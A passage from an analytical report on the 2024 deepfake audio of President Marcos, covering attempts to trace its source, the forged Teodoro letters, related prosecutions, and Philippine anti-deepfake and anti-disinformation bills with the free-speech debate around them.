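Google could probably resolve this quickly. If the channel took part in YouTube's advertising programme, its payment details should lead to a person or company. If it never joined, the advertising theory would be much weaker.

All of this concerns the uploader, who may not have made the recording. A copy was on TikTok by 20 April, and Dapat Balita could have taken the audio from there or somewhere else. A channel that wanted only views might have spread a recording that somebody else made for political reasons.

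### The forged Teodoro letters

The public case against China was more detailed for a forgery in 2026. In late September, news reports described letters supposedly sent by Defense Secretary Gilberto Teodoro to an American embassy officer in Manila, and images of two of them appeared in October. In one, Teodoro appeared to say that a clash at Ayungin Shoal, in which a Chinese coast guard crewman clubbed a Filipino sailor, had "achieved expected outcomes". The defence department said from the start that the letters were fake.

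Powell (2026), in *A Conspiracy Made in China*, argues that the forger thought in Chinese. One letter mentions "a batch of reliable contractors" with "complete qualifications" and a "good reputation". This wording is strange for a Harvard-trained lawyer, but translated phrase by phrase into Chinese, it becomes a stock formula that Chinese officials use when choosing contractors. Powell found a Chinese industry body using nearly the same wording that May. The letters also misuse "the", sometimes omitting it where English needs it and sometimes adding it unnecessarily. They have the same recipient and identical signatures, so they probably have the same author.

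The contractor formula is good evidence because it is specific. The missing articles are much weaker evidence, since Russian, Japanese and Urdu have no equivalent of "the" either. Powell also notes that social media accounts of the state-run China Daily promoted the letters, which shows that Chinese state media found them useful but not that Beijing wrote them. A forger's first language also does not show who employed the forger. A freelancer could have written the letters, or somebody could have run a Chinese draft through a translation program.

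Powell directs SeaLight, a group that publicises Chinese activity in the South China Sea, so he is not a neutral examiner, and much of his article mocks the forger. The title is also worded more confidently than the text, where he concedes that "we'll probably never know for sure". But he published the wording and his reasoning, so readers who distrust SeaLight can check the argument. The officials who suspected a foreign actor in April 2024 gave the public nothing comparable.

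The same method can be tried on the surviving transcript of the Marcos recording. Its Filipino is colloquial. It uses "pambubully" for "bullying", adding a Filipino prefix to an English verb as people in Manila do. The English is clumsier, as in "our rightfully own sea and maritime domains". This suggests the scriptwriter was more comfortable in Filipino than in English, which fits a local content business or political group. It doesn't exclude China, because Vitug lists the use of local voices among Beijing's tactics. A chatbot might also have written some of the script.

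### The legal trail

On 25 April, Justice Secretary Jesus Crispin Remulla ordered the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI), his department's investigative agency, to look into the recording. He wanted a "swift and comprehensive" inquiry and told the bureau to take legal action "if warranted", according to Pulta (2024) in *DOJ tasks NBI to probe ‘deepfake’ PBBM audio*.

The police had already named possible charges, mainly unlawful use of means of publication under Article 154 of the Revised Penal Code, which covers false news that may endanger public order or damage the interests of the state. Section 6 of the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 raises the penalty for such offences committed online. Manila Bulletin also listed computer-related identity theft under the same act. Article 154 looks like the easier fit, since the video presented an invented military order as news. A prosecutor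 would not have to prove that a foreign government was involved, but would need a suspect. A suspect in Pakistan would be difficult to bring to court in Manila.

In May, the Kapisanan ng Social Media Broadcasters ng Pilipinas, an association of social media broadcasters, complained to the ACG about people who had uploaded the recording. Its lawyer, Anna Tan, said the group had identified around ten of them on four or five sites. GMA News reported that the complaint also named a Reddit account for allegedly ridiculing Marcos and the religious leader Apollo Quiboloy.

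The Philippine Star reported in its headline that the uploaders had been "charged", but the group had only filed a complaint with the police. Jay Guillermo, who led the ACG's cyber response unit, told the group to show that it had authority to complain on the president's behalf. The group's chairman, Michael Raymond Aragon, argued that private citizens may complain about falsehoods, especially when national security is at risk.

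Guillermo also warned that the case could take months, because tracing an internet protocol (IP) address does not immediately reveal who was using it. Investigators first need the platform to disclose the IP addresses used to log in and the time of each login. They then ask the internet provider which customer had that address at the time. A mobile network may have given the same address to many customers at once, and a virtual private network would lead only to the company that runs it. Even a perfect match identifies only a subscription, so the police still have to show who was using it.

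More than a month after the recording appeared, Vitug wrote that none of the five government bodies looking into it had announced anything conclusive. She blamed a lack of resolve, capacity and skill. Slow answers from the platforms may also have contributed. No arrest, criminal charge or closing report in the case is publicly known, and the police have not named the "possible source" they announced on 27 April 2024. They charged a Davao vlogger in 2025, but over an unrelated fake.

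## What the Philippines did to prevent and punish later fakes

Most of the measures that followed the recording had other causes. Officials linked their agreements to the 2025 election and to rumours about Marcos's health, and three legislators had filed a deepfake bill before the recording existed. The NBI has since acted against several people, most of them public figures who posted under their own names, over other alleged fakes. The proposal most likely to have helped in April 2024 is part of a bill that the Senate has not passed. It would require platforms to keep an office in the Philippines where investigators can serve legal papers.

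### Coordination

House leaders called for an inquiry into the recording within a week of the denial, but no findings are publicly known. In 2025, a joint panel of House committees, the TriComm, held hearings on fake news. The testimony reported in PhilSTAR Life's *NBI files sedition raps vs. Harry Roque, vlogger Maharlika* (2025) concerned a later fake video that appeared to show Marcos taking drugs.

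In March 2025 the PCO and the CICC signed an agreement to fight deepfakes and disinformation. Alexander Ramos of the CICC said the agreement would create a National Deepfake Task Force under the PCO, with support from the DICT, the NBI and other agencies, according to GMA News' *PCO partners with CICC in combating fake news, deepfakes*. He also announced a detection app for accredited partners, mainly independent fact-checkers, with training in every region. He linked the app to the coming midterm elections. The GMA News report does not mention the 2024 recording.

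Ramos wanted fact-checkers, rather than the government, to announce that something was a deepfake. This would have been useful in April 2024, when the public had little more than the government's word that the audio was fake. But there is little sign that the app was widely used. In 2026, VERA Files, the kind of group Ramos had in mind, sent a suspect video of Marcos to analysts in India. The task force has produced no visible results either.

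On 13 April 2026 the PCO, the DICT and the Department of Justice signed a new agreement. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, PCO, DOJ formalize ‘Oplan Kontra Fake News’ amid rising deepfake threats* (2026) describes how they divided the work. The PCO handles public messages, the DICT runs reporting systems and provides technical help, and the Department of Justice evaluates cases and prosecutes under existing laws. A steering committee coordinates evidence handling and the response to viral posts.

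The immediate concern was false stories about Marcos's health. Dave Gomez, then the PCO secretary, said they had increased over the weekend and that he hoped to identify their source within the week, according to GMA News' *DOJ, PCO, DICT sign MOA vs misinformation, deepfakes*. Neither he nor the other officials quoted in the article mentioned the 2024 recording.

The results so far are modest. The PCO set up an Anti-Fake News Desk and a platform where the public can report suspicious posts, and by May it said it had referred several cases to the justice department (Chua, 2026, *More moves to regulate online disinformation*). In October a new communications secretary, Lino Cayetano, promised a stronger campaign and asked traditional media for help (Flores and Porcalla, 2026, *PCO steps up drive vs fake news*). No figures are available on how quickly the desk responds to reports or how many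 referrals have led to charges.

A shared reporting desk could have shortened the three-to-four-day delay in responding. In 2024 a citizen's tip went to the police, but the PCO had to issue the denial. The desk would have helped only if someone had reported the recording early and the PCO was slow because it didn't know about it. The agreement would have done less to find the uploader. It puts the DICT in charge of dealing with technology companies, which might have kept agencies from approaching Google separately, but it cannot require Google to hand over account records.

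### Prosecution

Officials responded much faster to the drug video, before either agreement existed. Duterte supporters first showed it at a rally in Los Angeles on 22 July 2024, the day of Marcos's annual address to Congress. Its publishers called it the "polvoron" video, after a crumbly Filipino sweet that stood for cocaine. The next day, the NBI and the police told a joint press conference that parts of the man's outer ear differed from the president's, VERA Files reported. Officials had some warning because Harry Roque, Duterte's former spokesman, had told a crowd in Canada that the video was coming. Unlike in April, they also had a face to examine.

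VERA Files sent two copies to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, the Indian group it used again in 2026. The copy from 22 July was of such poor quality that the results were mostly inconclusive. A better copy, posted on 25 August, showed signs of a face swap, in which software lays one person's face over another's. One tool's heat map showed the lower jaw as distinct from the rest of the face, and the analysts took the jaw to be the original face showing through. Another tool gave 67% confidence that AI had manipulated the face.

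GetReal Labs, a forensics company that examined the poorer copy, also found differences in the ears, the hairline and the structure of the face. It could not convincingly say that the man was Marcos. Ears are useful evidence because a face swap usually leaves the filmed person's ears unchanged. But a lookalike's ears would also differ from Marcos's, and blurry video can distort their shape. The evidence that the man was not Marcos is therefore stronger than the evidence that someone used AI.

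Roque told VERA Files that Claire Contreras, a vlogger known as Maharlika, had authenticated the video, but he did not supply a report. Contreras later read out a printed report of unknown origin, which said nobody had tampered with the video. She could not explain how she had established that the man was Marcos, and an untampered video could still show a lookalike.

In April 2025 the NBI filed complaints of inciting to sedition against Roque and Contreras, and complaints of cyberlibel and computer forgery against Contreras alone. Roque replied on Facebook that the case would finally prove the video authentic. He also asked why the NBI had filed it rather than the person whose reputation had supposedly been damaged. Contreras had already maintained that the video had not been tampered with.

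A week before those complaints became public, the vlogger Vicente "Pebbles" Cunanan told the TriComm that Roque was behind the video. She said he had told her about a raw version and an enhanced one, which she understood had been altered to look like Marcos. Her claim is one witness's allegation, and the NBI's complaints are also unproven. No court has publicly ruled on them.

Cunanan also described a dinner in Hong Kong on 7 April 2024 that Roque and several pro-Duterte figures attended. The dinner took place less than two weeks before the Marcos recording appeared, but her reported testimony was about the drug allegation and is not evidence of who made the recording.

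The alleged fake in the NBI's March 2025 case did not require AI. Agents arrested a vlogger who had allegedly added a sentence to a News5 report so that Marcos seemed to support legalising drugs, according to Daguno-Bersamina's *Vlogger arrested for manipulating Marcos statement*. In a video, the vlogger admitted earning a small amount from false information and asked the president to forgive her.

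The charge was almost certainly under Article 154 of the Revised Penal Code, the false-news provision that police had considered for the 2024 recording. Daguno-Bersamina reports it as Article 152, but that article defines who counts as a person in authority. The possible sentence of six months to six years fits Article 154 with the increase for online offences.

This case is the closest parallel to the recording, if Dapat Balita was a channel chasing views. In both cases someone attributed invented words to Marcos, and existing law was enough for an arrest once the NBI had a suspect within reach. NBI director Jaime Santiago said Facebook and TikTok were cooperating with investigators, but he did not mention Google, whose records the police needed in 2024.

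On 30 April 2026 the NBI arrested Jay Sonza, a former television host, for cyberlibel over allegedly fake medical records of Marcos. *Jay Sonza arrested over cyberlibel case* (2026) does not mention AI. The NBI had filed its complaint in February, before the three-agency agreement, which came 17 days before the arrest.

Roque, Contreras and Sonza were easy to identify because they are public figures, so their cases are poor evidence that the authorities have become better at tracing an anonymous channel.

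### Deepfake bills and election rules

On 25 October 2023, about six months before the recording, three House members from the Revilla family filed a bill to define and punish harmful deepfakes. It went to the House committee on information and communications technology on 8 November and stayed there even after the recording came out, according to the legislative record in the Senate of the Philippines' *AN ACT DEFINING DEEPFAKE AND THE IMPOSITION OF PENALTIES THEREFOR* (2023).

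The same three members filed a new version, House Bill 250, on 30 June 2025. Policy Observatory's *AN ACT TO COMBAT THE MALICIOUS USE OF DEEPFAKE TECHNOLOGY* (2025) reproduces the text. The bill covers realistic media, made largely by technical means, in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. Altered audio would have to begin with a spoken warning. Using a deepfake to defame, deceive, defraud or incite violence would carry 12 to 20 years in prison, a fine of 5 to 10 million pesos, or both.

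In their explanatory note, the sponsors mention pornography and Filipino celebrities but not the Marcos recording. The Foundation for Media Alternatives' *Regulating Risk* likewise links the recent AI bills to sexual deepfakes, including those of the actress Angel Aquino, who testified before the Senate.

House Bill 250 would have given prosecutors a simple charge against the maker of the recording, since they would not have had to prove a threat to national security. But up to 20 years in prison is a very heavy penalty for an offence that could cover trivial deceptions. The bill puts no duties on platforms, so it would not have helped find the maker. The spoken warning would not have helped either, because someone who wants to deceive listeners will leave it out.

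For the May 2025 elections, the Commission on Elections (Comelec) issued Resolution No. 11064, which required candidates and parties to register their campaign accounts and disclose their use of AI. The rules covered campaigning, and the recording had appeared more than a year before the vote.

In November 2026, as legislators prepared for the 2028 elections, a House committee approved a bill to regulate social media and AI during campaigns (Radyo Pilipinas, *Regulasyon sa social media at AI sa eleksyon, aprubado na sa komite*, 2026). Comelec is also studying whether to make it an election offence to use AI to spread false information against candidates. The offence could become a ground for disqualification.

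### House Bill 9465

The most ambitious proposal is House Bill 9465, the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act. Its lead author is Sandro Marcos, the House majority leader and the president's eldest son. The bill merges 16 similar measures, according to Bulatlat's *Swift dev’t of anti-disinformation bill alarms groups* (2026). An anti-disinformation bill joined the government's priority list on 10 February 2026, according to *NEWS Room and media*, the news page of LEDAC, a council that coordinates legislation between the president and Congress.

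The House passed the bill against fake news and troll farms on 3 June by 286 votes to three, with seven abstentions, according to Manila Bulletin's *House OKs anti-fake news, troll farms bill on 3rd reading* (2026). The sponsors cited troll farms, foreign influence operations and false information in general as reasons for the bill, but none of their reported statements mentions the April 2024 recording.

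To convict someone of the main offence, a prosecutor would have to prove three things:

1. The person published, spread, financed, directed or materially assisted false information.
2. They knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
3. They specifically intended to put national security under serious threat or to cause "verifiable public harm".

A conviction would carry six to 12 years in prison, a fine of 500,000 to 2 million pesos (about $8,000 to $32,500), or both. The bill also covers AI-generated or altered images, video and audio released without adequate disclosure. Whoever releases them must know that the material is deceptive and intend the same kinds of harm, according to Manila Bulletin's *Fake news peddlers beware* (2026). Another clause prohibits impersonating a real person to spread disinformation that causes public harm or threatens national security.

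These clauses seem to be meant for cases like a cloned recording of the president announcing retaliation against China, but the intent requirement could be a serious obstacle. If the uploader wanted views, a prosecutor might struggle to show that he specifically intended to harm the public or threaten national security. The bill would allow a longer sentence than Article 154, but a case under it might be harder to prove because Article 154 does not depend on what the publisher hoped to achieve.

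The platform duties would have been more useful. Each platform operating in the country would need a legal entity or permanent office to receive summonses and official notices. It would have to disclose paid content, publish yearly transparency reports, act on notices of unlawful content, explain removals and let users appeal. Platforms that reach at least 10% of the population each month would also need risk assessments, independent audits and local compliance officers, and would have to give approved researchers access to data.

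A platform that failed to comply could be fined 1 to 10 million pesos. For grave or repeated violations, the largest platforms could be fined up to 6% of their annual Philippine revenue. The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar structure and the same 6% limit, but applies it to worldwide turnover, so the Philippine maximum would be far smaller.

A local office would have given the CICC somewhere to deliver its April 2024 request to Google. Google might still not have answered quickly, because investigators would have needed legal authority to get the records and Google could have contested the request. Researchers with access to data might also have established the upload time and view count. Requiring a local office and data access for researchers would not have made the PCO notice the recording sooner.

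### The free-speech dispute

After the bill's second reading, Human Rights Watch issued a statement, *Philippines*, calling on legislators to withdraw the bill because of its "vague and overly broad language". Under the bill, harm must be material and concrete, and offence or confusion is not enough. But harm can include obstructing essential government functions, and Human Rights Watch thinks officials could use that provision against critics of police operations. It also objects that the largest platforms would have to coordinate with the DICT on takedown requests without independent oversight.

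The bill's sponsors say they deliberately made the offence narrow. "It does not criminalize criticism of government", said Lordan Suan, who chairs the House committee on public information. The bill expressly protects political opinion, satire, journalism, whistleblowing and academic work, among other speech. Liking, sharing or reposting would be a crime only if prosecutors proved that the person knowingly and materially took part in the prohibited conduct with the required intent, so most people who shared the Marcos recording would not have been liable. *Fake news bill in Philippines* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that Sandro Marcos called the critics' concerns "actually very valid" but denied any wish to censor.

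Suan's answer is persuasive about who should be convicted, but less so about who might be arrested. In CIVICUS's *PHILIPPINES* (2026), the lawyer Josalee Deinla argues that most of the safeguards would apply only after an investigation had begun, when a journalist might already have faced detention and legal costs. Cepeda quotes Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank, as saying that the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020 also set a demanding test for intent, but that the authorities have since used it to prosecute critics.

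Some of the vagueness is easy to fix. Deinla points out that the bill defines both "false information" and "disinformation" and uses both in its offences, which leaves an accused person unsure which test applies. Human Rights Watch notes that the bill requires platforms to give users an "SoR" but never defines the term. In European law it stands for "statement of reasons", which fits the duty to explain removals. Settling who should decide whether a statement is false would be much harder, because such statements are often about the government.

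Deinla also criticises the penalties as unbalanced because individuals face prison while platforms face only administrative sanctions. She somewhat understates those sanctions, which include the 6% fine. But the 2024 case supports her emphasis on platforms, since the police already had a criminal law that applied and lacked only a suspect's name.

### The bill in the Senate

The Senate had begun work on its own proposals before the House vote. On 15 December 2025, its committee on public information held a hearing on two bills by Vicente Sotto III, then the Senate president, according to UNTV News (2025). The bills' aims included punishing malicious false information and making platforms' algorithms more transparent. At another hearing, on 11 February 2026, senators pressed the platforms to cooperate with the government, UNTV News (2026) reported.

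A change of Senate leadership in June then left the committee without a chair. Cepeda reported on 10 August that the committee had yet to start discussing the bills. Given the earlier hearings, this must mean it had not discussed them since the leadership change. On 2 September CIVICUS described House Bill 9465 as awaiting Senate approval. No Senate vote had been reported by early December 2026, and the bill is not law.

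Some Senate proposals go further on removing content. One would create a Digital Media Integrity Council, made up mostly of executive agencies, that could order content taken down within 48 hours, according to IFEX's *How the anti-disinformation bill poses a danger to press freedom* (2026). Carlo Nazareno of the digital rights group Democracy.net.ph objects that such takedowns need a court order under a Supreme Court ruling. Deinla describes another bill that would let the justice department's cybercrime office order takedowns and block access to sites.

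These powers would have made little difference to the first Dapat Balita channel, which was offline about 31 hours after the denial even without them. They might have removed the reposts still circulating on 10 May. But a takedown order would not have produced an earlier denial, and it could have destroyed the public evidence even sooner unless it also required someone to save a copy.
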